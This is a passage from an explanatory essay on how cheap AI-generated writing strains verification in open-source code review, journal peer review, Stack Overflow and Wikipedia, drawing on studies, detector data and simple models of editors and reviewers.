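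The tests did not hold back the load for the whole year. In early October Stenberg still saw no flood of code contributions, but by October 24 changes made with AI had risen steeply. Their quality varied, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what their AI agents had written. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Many of the changes were welcome, and by late November the project had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. But the changes still took up more of Stenberg's time, because maintainers approve each one by hand. The tests save maintainers from reading code that doesn't work, but they will filter out less as AI gets better at writing code.

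The company that ordered its developers to double their output had a similar flood of apparently sound work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers there. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is decent evidence that quality held up, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and the firm's many silent approvals may have made that less likely.

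Experts may volunteer to check a true claim if it is valuable enough. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), relays the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result, so they had done much of the checking before other researchers saw the paper. By contrast, many people who submit reports to curl pass on hundreds of lines of AI text and leave the maintainers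 to work out what the problem is.

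## Choosing what to examine when polish is cheap

Most journals cannot test papers automatically the way curl tests proposed code. When editors receive more papers than reviewers can read, they start with *triage*, a quick look to decide which papers get a full check. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, a managing editor looks for plagiarism and similar problems, a deputy editor decides whether the paper should go further, and a senior editor decides whether to send it to reviewers. Editors cannot verify the results at this stage, so they rely partly on what they can see quickly, such as clear writing, knowledge of earlier work and the project's ambition.

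Some of these features are *costly signals*, which indicate quality because weak arguers find them harder to produce. Suppose authors will spend up to ten extra days to get past the editor, and a good literature review takes an expert four days and a novice twelve. Only the expert will write one, so the editor can treat it as evidence of expertise. If AI cuts these times to twenty minutes and an hour, the expert is still three times as fast, but both will write one, and the editor can no longer use it to tell them apart.

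Something similar has happened in hiring. Achim cites work by Galdin and Silbert (2025), who found that AI made tailored job applications less informative and left employers less able to identify stronger workers.

### More papers and fewer willing reviewers

Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up about 20% from 3.5 million the year before, and Springer Nature received 3.1 million, up more than 30%, according to company figures that Achim collected. The number of published papers grew by about 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century. The submission totals probably include many resubmitted papers.

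The growth has since sped up. Josh Dahl, who manages the submission system ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that journals using the system received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Small journals often depend on part-time editors and volunteers. Dahl notes that weak AI-assisted papers could produce this pattern, but so could honest researchers in growing fields looking for new places to publish.

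Editors have responded by rejecting more papers without outside review, which is called desk rejection. ScholarOne's journals issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Desk rejections grew by 72% over that time, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%. Much of the extra work therefore fell on the editors who do the initial screening.

Reviewers have become harder to recruit. In 2018 they accepted 43% of invitations from ScholarOne's journals, and in 2024 only 22%, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). The number of reviews that people agreed to write did not fall, because the number of invitations more than doubled. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average member agreed to roughly a third fewer reviews. This is a rough estimate because the periods behind the figures don't match exactly.

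AI did not start this decline. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Poor targeting also contributes. *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning*, by Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, reports that editors rely most on the search methods that work worst, and that people who already have a relationship with the journal accept most often. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer.

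### What happened at *Organization Science*

In *More Versus Better*, four of the journal's editors (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied its records of 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Outsiders rarely see such data, because journals don't publish the papers they reject. Submissions were 42% higher in the 23 months ending in November 2025 than in the 23 months ending in November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earlier period already includes a year of AI use.

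The editors ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. These are the outcomes for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

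Light use of AI seems to have done no harm, but papers with scores above 30% did much worse. Some papers, especially recent ones with high scores, have no recorded decision yet. Leaving them out only slightly changes the share of papers invited to revise, to 12.4% in the lowest group and 3.5% in the highest.

These figures show how well the detector would have worked for triage. If the journal had rejected, unread, every paper that scored above 70%, it would have sent 6% fewer papers to reviewers and lost 3% of the papers it invited authors to revise. With a cutoff of 30%, it would have sent 18% fewer papers to reviewers but lost 11% of those it invited authors to revise. Gartenberg and colleagues advise against automatic rejection, partly because authors would learn to get around it.

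The study does not show that AI made papers worse, because authors with weaker papers may use AI more. When the editors compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted the decision, although hard-to-read prose still did. Some editors may also have recognised AI prose and held it against the paper, though Gartenberg and colleagues think this unlikely.

The study's conclusion that AI caused nearly all the growth in submissions is less secure. The number of papers with little or no AI text fell, and the number of AI-assisted papers rose by more than that. But an author who would have submitted anyway and now writes with AI moves from one group to the other without adding to the total.

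Better evidence that AI increased the number of papers comes from how authors responded to rewards. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began to rank business schools by their publications in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Gartenberg et al. matched 48 schools that then published much more in those journals with 48 that did not. After ChatGPT came out, total submissions rose more at the schools that had responded to the ranking, and the difference was entirely in papers with AI text. The estimate shrinks by a third without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Gartenberg et al. call their measure of incentives noisy.

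Detection errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. In an independent test, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed at most about 4% of AI texts. But it checks only wording, so it misses AI use in analysis or coding. The editors also scored 230 full manuscripts and found that the abstract is an imperfect guide to the rest of a paper.

Triage at *Organization Science* seems to have held up, since few papers with high scores got through. But the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 papers a year. A small journal with 81% more submissions may not find that many volunteers.

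### When complex prose stopped indicating quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the same change across many fields. They collected 2.1 million papers posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, online archives for papers that have usually not yet been peer reviewed. To find AI text, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in AI rewrites of those abstracts. They counted an author as an AI user from the author's first flagged paper onwards.

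Authors who adopted AI increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not. Across groups of authors, the gains ranged from 24% to 89%.

These gains may not all come from AI. An author who becomes more productive for a while for some other reason posts more papers and so is more likely to have one flagged, which can make the increase look like a result of adopting AI. Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish causation and their method misses authors who heavily edit AI text. But their data end in mid-2024, and AI systems have since become far better at both research and writing.

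They also tested whether complex writing still indicated good work. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

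Suppose an editor can't tell human-written papers from AI-assisted ones. Journals publish 50% of complex human-written papers, 30% of complex AI-assisted ones, and 40% of plainly written papers of either kind. If the two groups are equally large and equally complex, journals publish 40% of complex papers overall, the same as for plain ones, so complexity doesn't help the editor choose which papers to examine. But AI-assisted papers are more complex on average, so an editor who still prefers complex prose will pick too many of the weaker papers.

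Complex writing was never a reliable sign of a good paper at every journal. At *Organization Science*, more readable papers were less likely to be desk-rejected, even after Gartenberg et al. adjusted for AI use. Editors should therefore check which visible features predict good papers at their own journals, and check again as AI changes.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may fall back on authors' reputations. This would hurt newcomers, who benefit most from cheap help with writing. The experiment Kuhle cites, which used the Nobel laureate's name, suggests that reputation already has a large effect.

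Both studies treated editors' and reviewers' decisions as a measure of quality and did not check whether the papers' claims were true. The studies therefore cannot show how many flawed papers passed or how many sound ones were rejected.

### Reviews written by AI

Pangram, the company behind the detector, analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement. The papers were more often human work, and only 9% of them had more than half AI text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026.

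Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from alarming results. But it ran its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reports that the detector never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one human review in a hundred, those errors would make up only about 600 of the 15,899 flagged reviews. They could still harm individual reviewers. A flagged review may also contain the reviewer's own judgment, if they read the paper and had AI turn their notes into prose.

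Each paper received about four reviews. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 60% of papers got at least one and about 20% got two or more. Organisers counting completed reviews would have seen no shortage.

ICLR (2025) responded by requiring reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holding them responsible for what it writes. Careless use could lead the conference to reject a reviewer's own papers, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. Many journals have no such rules. Silverchair reports that 53% of reviewers in its survey use AI, most of them without guidance from publishers.

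AI-written reviews also seem to differ in content. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data, where a false result might be easier to find. These reviews had no detectable effect on editors' decisions. The editors who ran the study think their colleagues probably ignored these reviews and relied on the other reviewers or their own judgment. If so, those papers had fewer useful reviews than the records suggest. How well AI can find errors in papers is a separate question.

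### How cheaper writing can reduce verified knowledge

In Achim's model, checking can get worse even if the number of researchers stays the same and the editor makes the best possible decisions. Each researcher knows how good their own work is. The editor sees only the project's scope (how ambitious and extensive it is) and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine projects of each scope. Deeper review establishes more knowledge but takes more time, and an extra hour of review establishes more when the research is good.

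Researchers in the model want deep review, because their work counts only as far as review establishes it. To use reviewers' time well, the editor wants to reserve most of it for strong researchers. The editor therefore offers a standard track and an ambitious one with more valuable review. A weak researcher stays on the standard track as long as

v(ambitious) − v(standard) ≤ c(ambitious) − c(standard)

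Here v is the value the weak researcher expects review to establish on each track, and c is the cost of producing the project. The left side is the weak researcher's gain from imitating a strong one, and the right side is the extra cost of doing so.

Suppose the ambitious track offers weak researchers a gain of 3 but requires extra effort worth 4, so they stay away. Then AI cuts the extra effort to 1. To keep them out, the editor can demand three times as much additional scope. This brings the extra effort back to 3 if effort rises in proportion to scope, but it also triples the additional material reviewers must check. Alternatively, the editor can cut the gain to 1 by giving ambitious projects less review and standard ones more, which moves reviewers' time from strong research to weak research. Achim proves that as production takes less effort, keeping any fixed gain would eventually require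 more than any finite amount of reviewing time.

Once writing takes very little effort, further progress in writing cannot increase the knowledge that a fixed number of reviewing hours establishes, and may reduce it. Achim shows that this holds even if the editor combines the two responses, by comparing two dates after that point. The pair of tracks that works best at the later date was also available at the earlier one. Imitation took slightly more effort then, so the same tracks would have deterred weak researchers at least as well, while taking the same reviewing time and establishing the same knowledge. The earlier editor could therefore have done at least as well as the later one.

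Reviewers volunteer less time when each hour establishes less, which makes the loss larger. If the burden on reviewers rises with the square of their hours, and 1% more reviewing normally adds 0.5% more knowledge, then a loss that would be 3% at constant hours becomes 4%, because reviewers work 2% fewer hours. The decline can end if the editor gives up and treats everyone alike, but under some conditions it continues indefinitely.

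The loss arises only because the editor cannot observe quality, so any early information about quality that authors cannot manipulate helps. The editors at *Organization Science* may already get some by reading the paper before assigning review, which the editor in the model does not do. Fees that rise with a project's scope could also replace the effort that imitation once required.

The model also assumes that AI makes research easier to produce but doesn't make it better or easier to check. This assumption is the most likely to fail as AI improves. Achim shows that faster checking raises both knowledge and reviewers' willingness to help, so AI that sped up checking enough could offset the loss.

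The assumption that every researcher wants deep review is doubtful for people who know their results are wrong. A paper mill, for example, would rather avoid it. If deep review scared off such authors, the editor could offer it for ambitious projects without attracting imitators, and the mechanism would weaken.

The loss begins even when reviewing hours are held constant, so the result does not depend on the volunteers. The theorem applies only once writing is cheap enough, and Achim does not estimate when that happens. Before that point, cheaper production can increase verified knowledge by making more projects worth doing. Even afterwards, society may benefit overall if the savings from cheaper research exceed the value of the lost knowledge.

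### How authors and reviewers can lower standards together

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the clever editor and lets reviewers choose how carefully to work. Authors either explore uncertain questions or write whatever is likely to be accepted. Reviewers either check carefully or go by superficial signs of merit. Each side gradually adopts whichever approach benefits it more, which depends on what the other side is doing.

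In their main example, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of papers written for acceptance. Superficial reviewers do the reverse. An acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and an exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce, against 0.1 for one written for acceptance. If all reviewers are careful, writing for acceptance therefore loses 0.2 in expected acceptances and saves 0.1 in costs. If y is the share of superficial reviews and x the share of authors who write for acceptance, the advantages of the less careful choice are

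authors: −0.1 + 0.4y

reviewers: −0.2 + 0.4x

Authors switch to writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers switch to superficial reviewing once more than half of authors write for acceptance, because the heavier load makes careful work more tiring. If both shares are above these thresholds, each pushes the other towards 100%, and if both are below, they fall towards zero. If only one is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which side adjusts faster.

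Both final states have an acceptance rate of 65%, so a conference that tracked only its acceptances would see no difference. But if an accepted paper written for acceptance has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, total value falls by 40%. Liu and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which papers written for acceptance are worth 20% more and the state with superficial reviewing produces more value.

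The 21% of ICLR reviews that were AI-generated isn't comparable to the 25% threshold, because the numbers in the example are invented and a review can be careful or superficial whether an AI or a human wrote it.

Higher output can make even careful reviewing unstable. With careful reviewers, each paper written for acceptance gives its author 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and each exploratory paper gives 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. If AI let only authors who write for acceptance produce 29% more papers, writing for acceptance would give authors more in total than exploratory work, whatever reviewers did. Kusumegi and colleagues found larger gains, but for AI users in general. If AI raised everyone's output equally, the balance between the two kinds of author under careful review would not change.

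In an earlier model by You and colleagues, authors also stop investing in truth when checks become rare. Liu et al. add reviewers who respond to the authors, which makes recovery harder. In their example, partial measures fail once superficial reviewing is established, but exploration would return if careful checks decided the outcome of more than 75% of submissions. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can also work if it lasts until authors and reviewers each have enough reason to continue without it. In Achim's model, a temporary boost has no lasting effect, because the editor still cannot see who is strong once it ends.

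The two models also give an editor different problems to watch for. In Achim's model, reviewers are careful but give less time, so the editor should see more refusals. In Liu's, they may keep producing reviews that are worth less, so the editor has to check review quality. Refusals and AI-written reviews have both become more common, but refusals began to rise long before modern AI, and nobody has yet shown that either mechanism caused these increases.

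Careful reviewers may also need more than the manuscript. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of papers by automated research systems. The auditors had planted problems such as leaked test data. Checking the manuscript alone gave the right verdict 53.7% of the time, and adding records of the work, such as code, raised this to 81.5%. An editor who asks for these records at submission may learn more from them than from the prose, at least until authors learn to fake them convincingly.

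### The case for making writing easier

The old signal, polished prose, also excluded good work, because a journal that favours it selects partly for where its authors grew up. A native speaker can write fluent English with little effort even when the research is weak, while an excellent researcher from elsewhere can take weeks to do the same.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI helped most where the language barrier was probably highest. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, output rose by 43% on arXiv and by about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 24% to 46%. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the difference is large. AI users also cited somewhat newer work and more books, and did not concentrate on already famous papers. This is some evidence against the fear that AI sends everyone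 to the same sources.

These researchers may not have gained better access to journals. Gartenberg and colleagues found that teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate at *Organization Science* 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after controlling for readability, AI use and the date. Using more AI did not narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, AI text was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for these. The two studies are compatible, because archives accept most papers that meet basic standards, while a selective journal judges the research as well as the English. Teams abroad may also have faced other obstacles, such as unfamiliarity with the theories the journal favours.

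If AI mainly helps good researchers publish work they would not otherwise have written up, rejecting papers because they contain AI text would lose much of the benefit. New authors can also become reviewers. According to NISO, researchers in East and Southeast Asia accept invitations to review more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Editors who recruit them would gain reviewers from some of the regions where AI has increased output the most.

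## Removing plausible wrong answers on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

A journal editor can keep a doubtful paper from readers while reviewers examine it. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit, mostly publish first and check afterwards, so readers may rely on a wrong answer before any volunteer checks it. Both sites used to judge a contribution mainly by its content. Since ChatGPT came out, both have decided to exclude most AI text, whether or not it is correct.

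### How the two sites normally correct mistakes

On Stack Overflow, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Anyone who spots a mistake can mention it in a comment or edit the answer. Votes mostly affect where an answer appears on the page. An answer stays up unless experienced users vote to delete it or a volunteer moderator steps in.

Volunteers corrected wrong answers inconsistently long before AI. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied answers that someone had noticed were out of date, such as one recommending an old security protocol. Contributors updated only 20.5% of them. More than half of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when posted.

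The points system also rewarded guessing. When ChatGPT came out, an upvote on an answer earned its author ten points of reputation and a downvote took away two, so an author who got four downvotes for every upvote still gained reputation. Downvoting an answer also took a point from the voter. And a vote doesn't show whether the voter ran the code, so the next expert has to check the answer from scratch.

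Edits to Wikipedia articles normally appear at once. Volunteers patrol recent changes and new pages, and can undo an edit with a click. If others disagree, they argue about it on the article's talk page. To remove a whole article, an editor can propose deletion, which goes ahead if nobody objects in time, or open a debate, which usually lasts a week. An administrator can delete the page without a debate ("speedy deletion") in a short list of obvious cases.

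Deciding whether an edit should be undone may take much longer than undoing it. Suppose someone spends five minutes generating an article with 20 citations. A volunteer who takes four minutes to check each source against the text will spend 80 minutes. If five people then spend 15 minutes each on a deletion debate, volunteers will have spent more than two and a half hours on the article, about thirty times as long as it took to generate. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put in significant effort so that others don't have to clean up after them, but only the difficulty of writing an encyclopedia article enforced that contract.

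### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderators' strike

Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Candid.Technology's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT* reports that they did so because the answers were too often wrong, usually looked good, and were very easy to produce. Users posted thousands of them, and it often took someone who knew the subject to see that an answer was bad. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, the moderators meant the ban as a temporary way to slow the rise in such answers.

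Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) bans all generative AI in posts, including its use to reword an answer the user wrote. The ban has outlasted several generations of AI systems.

The worst dispute was over how sure a moderator has to be before removing a post. Each site in Stack Overflow's question-and-answer network made its own decision about ChatGPT, according to a contributor to *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. In late May 2023, the company that runs the network told moderators that in nearly all cases they should stop removing posts and suspending users on suspicion of AI use. It believed that moderators were wrongly punishing people and that detection software was unreliable. Moderators objected that wrong answers would pile up and that their private instructions were stricter than the published policy. Many stopped work on June 5. The strike lasted until August,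 when the two sides agreed on what kinds of evidence moderators could act on, and the ban stayed in place.

Stack Overflow now receives far fewer questions than before ChatGPT, because many programmers ask an AI system instead. Fewer posts need checking, but checking hasn't necessarily caught up, since people who stop visiting the site also stop voting and commenting.

### How often readers missed the errors

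The best-known measurement from this period supports the moderators. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from the site to ChatGPT, checked the answers by hand, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers who were shown both ChatGPT's answers and human ones preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, largely because they were thorough and well written. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

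The sample was only twelve people, and they preferred the human answer in most cases. But voting can go wrong even when most readers aren't fooled. If half of ChatGPT's answers contain errors and readers overlook two-fifths of those, then about 20 wrong answers in every 100 get past readers who are carefully comparing them with another answer.

The 52% error rate is out of date because Kabir and colleagues tested an early ChatGPT that could not run its code before answering. Systems like the ones that found curl's flaws in 2026 will get far fewer than half of ordinary programming questions wrong.

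The 39% figure is harder to update. The remaining errors are probably subtler, and readers who have seen many correct answers may check less. Suppose a newer system gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and readers miss four of those five. Each answer would be much less likely to be wrong without readers noticing than in 2023, but a site that received five times as many answers would again have 20 unnoticed wrong answers for every 100 answers it used to receive.

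### How Wikipedia came to exclude AI text

Wikipedia moved more slowly. In 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair AI text. For an early estimate of how much there was, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors so that each wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged about 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, which leaves at least 4% after allowing for false alarms.

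Wiki Education, which teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, found a similar rate in its own courses. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the detector Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022, or 5.8%. The participants had training and an instructor, so they may not resemble other newcomers. Both estimates are too old to show how much AI text arrives in late 2026.

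The typical fault in AI-written text has shifted from invented books and dead links to real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, says in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that current systems can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, has found some failure of this kind in every student text that Pangram flagged. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real German and French publications. Both were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

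This matters more on Wikipedia than elsewhere because its editors are supposed to show that a published source supports what they write. A true sentence with the wrong footnote still doesn't meet that requirement, and a volunteer has to open the source to discover the mismatch.

In August 2025 Wikipedia editors let administrators delete certain AI-generated pages immediately, under a rule called G15. A supporter of the rule told 404 Media that it is a problem if people can generate bogus content faster than editors can delete it (*Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). According to an older version of Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, the rule originally covered AI pages "without human review" and relied on three signs. One was text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other two were citation problems,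 such as references to works that don't exist.

All three are signs of carelessness as much as of AI use. Someone who leaves the chatbot's greeting in an article has almost certainly not checked the rest, so an administrator can infer within a few seconds that the article is unchecked, which would otherwise take an hour to establish. Editors have since renamed the rule to cover "unambiguously" AI-generated pages, which emphasizes where the text came from.

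Wikipedia editors then adopted a general rule in two steps. On November 24, 2025, they adopted a guideline against using AI to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On March 20, 2026, they replaced it with a much broader one. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use AI to generate or rewrite article content. They may still use it to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that it adds no content and they review the result, and to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance.

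The translation exception lets some errors back in. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors investigated OKA, an organisation that pays contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles. The editors found that OKA told contractors to paste the articles into popular chatbots. Its instructions also said to check the output, but a contractor with many articles to translate has little reason to check each one slowly.

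### Telling who wrote a page

A rule about origin requires someone to work out where a text came from. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites research in which experts correctly identified 90% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. The share of tags that are mistaken depends on how common AI text is, so the conclusion in an older version of the page that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake does not always hold.

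If 5% of 1,000 new pages are AI-generated, the expert catches 45 of the 50 but also wrongly flags 31 human-written pages, so about 40% of the flagged pages are human-written. If half the pages are AI-generated, that share falls below 4%. Patrollers can therefore reduce their share of false accusations by checking only pages that already seem suspicious. The skill is also rarer than people think. In a study of German theses that the advice page cites, readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. At those rates, if 5% of texts were AI-generated, more than 90% of accusations would be false.

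Detection software does better, but Wikipedia's rules don't accept a detector score as a reason for speedy deletion. When Wiki Education ran a detector on student work from before ChatGPT, it flagged nothing. That is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many older articles were checked. With 300, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%.

Many of the signs also go out of date. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that in 2025 editors looked for em dashes, curly quotation marks and words such as "moreover" and "breathtaking". The advice page's October 2026 list of the most common signs has none of these, but includes stray formatting code, AI-written edit summaries and disclaimers about which sources were available. Newer AI systems also praise their subjects more subtly.

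Volunteers can accidentally make AI-written articles harder to catch by tidying the bold type but leaving the false citations. Wikipedia's advice page therefore asks them not to treat the signs of AI writing as the problem to fix. The signs also become less reliable as people who write their own text pick up phrases from AI.

In late September 2026 Wikipedia switched on a tool that warns users when text they paste into the editor contains hidden data from a major chatbot. Checking for this data is more reliable than judging style, but anyone can avoid the warning by retyping the text or removing the data first. The tool will mostly stop people who didn't know the rule, though they may well be most of the people who paste chatbot text.

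### Judging each post or excluding a class

A participant in the Python developers' forum thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* asked whether to ban such answers, as Stack Overflow had, or to handle them case by case like any other unhelpful post. The second option sounds fairer, and it would be better if checkers had unlimited time, because a correct answer helps the reader whoever wrote it.

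The case for a ban is that volunteers can judge whether AI wrote a post faster than they can judge its merits. Suppose a site receives 200 posts, half of them AI-written, and volunteers have ten hours to review them. Judging a post on its merits takes 30 minutes, so they can check 20. Judging whether AI wrote it takes three minutes, so they can check all 200. Suppose also that they identify AI posts as accurately as the experts above, and that one in ten human posts is wrong. The table shows the results if half of the AI posts are wrong, as in Kabir's study, and if only 5% are.

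| AI posts that are wrong | Rule | Wrong posts removed | Correct posts removed | Wrong posts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Merit | 6 | 0 | 54 |
| 50% | Origin | 45 | 48 | 15 |
| 5% | Merit | 1–2 | 0 | 13–14 |
| 5% | Origin | 5 | 88 | 10 |

With the AI of 2022, the ban removes about one correct post for every wrong one, and moderators might accept that to protect the site's reputation. With the better system, it removes about 18 correct posts for every wrong one, and most of the remaining errors are in human posts, which the ban doesn't cover. So the Stack Overflow moderators' 2022 argument for the ban gets weaker as AI improves, unless AI answers do other harm, such as driving away the people who write the human ones.

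The argument is stronger for Wikipedia. A post there can be correct but cite sources that don't support it, so the relevant error rate may have fallen much less than the rate of false statements. If AI systems learn to match claims to sources, this reason will no longer apply either.

A ban also penalizes people who admit to using AI more than those who lie about it, who may keep their posts. curl's reporters soon stopped admitting to it. Stack Overflow's rule against rewording hurts people who know the answer but write poor English, the group that gained most from AI in Kusumegi and colleagues' study of researchers. Wikipedia's exception for polishing one's own text helps them but makes the rule harder to enforce, since a polished paragraph can look the same as a generated one.

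People who never used AI can also be accused of it. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing describes a false accusation over an article that was mostly the editor's own work. Two formal complaints had not resolved the matter. This is one side of an unfinished dispute, but it shows why an innocent author may struggle. Nobody can easily prove that they wrote a paragraph unaided, whereas an author accused of giving a false citation can produce the source.

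Wikipedia editors need more than stylistic signs of AI use before they punish anyone. The guideline advises them to look at whether the text meets the site's content policies and at the person's recent edits. In practice, then, editors often enforce the ban on AI-generated text using evidence about the text's quality.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content combines the two more deliberately. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they can undo that person's matching edits without reviewing each one. Pages that only this person worked on can go after five days if nobody objects. At least one of four conditions must apply:

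1. The person is blocked for AI use.
2. The person has become inactive, with no more than five article edits in the last 30 days.
3. The person has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up.
4. Editors on a noticeboard have agreed that removal is appropriate.

The edits must also fit the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated, and a blocked person gets about a week to appeal first. Anyone can restore the text, but only after closely checking it and its sources.

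If someone has made 200 doubtful edits and each takes ten minutes to check, a full review takes about 33 hours. Editors can instead check 15 in two and a half hours and, if those establish a pattern of errors, remove the rest unchecked. Some good edits will be lost, but any editor who thinks one is worth keeping can spend ten minutes checking it. This puts the work back on the person who wants the text published, much as it was when writing was hard.

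The condition about inactivity is the weak point, because people who have left the site are the least likely to notice that their work is gone, and on an obscure subject there may be nobody else who would. The lack of an objection therefore doesn't show that a removal was right, since it may have gone unnoticed.

### How much evidence there is that either site succeeded

*Unraveling the Impact*, the most direct attempt to measure the effects of the Stack Overflow ban, compares the site with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit, before and after the ban. Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone relative to AskProgramming's, and they received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time. The study checks its findings against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which happened at a different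 time and for other reasons.

This is reasonable evidence that the ban changed the answers, but weaker evidence that it made them more correct, because upvotes come from the same readers whom plausible errors mislead. The ban's effects are also hard to separate from those of ChatGPT itself, because the ban began within a week of ChatGPT's release, when programmers were starting to take their simple questions elsewhere. If Stack Overflow lost more of those questions than AskProgramming did, its remaining questions would have been harder and the answers longer even without a ban. The same shift could also explain some of the shortfall in newcomers.

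There is less evidence for Wikipedia. Lebleu, a founder of the cleanup project, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" when it began, partly because less obvious AI articles would still stay up for a week of debate. Seven months later, 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quoted an editor who said that more and more administrative reports concerned AI and that "editors were being overwhelmed". Some of the increase may reflect better detection. But faster deletion of the worst pages had evidently not made the work manageable for volunteers, or they would have had less reason to want a wider ban.

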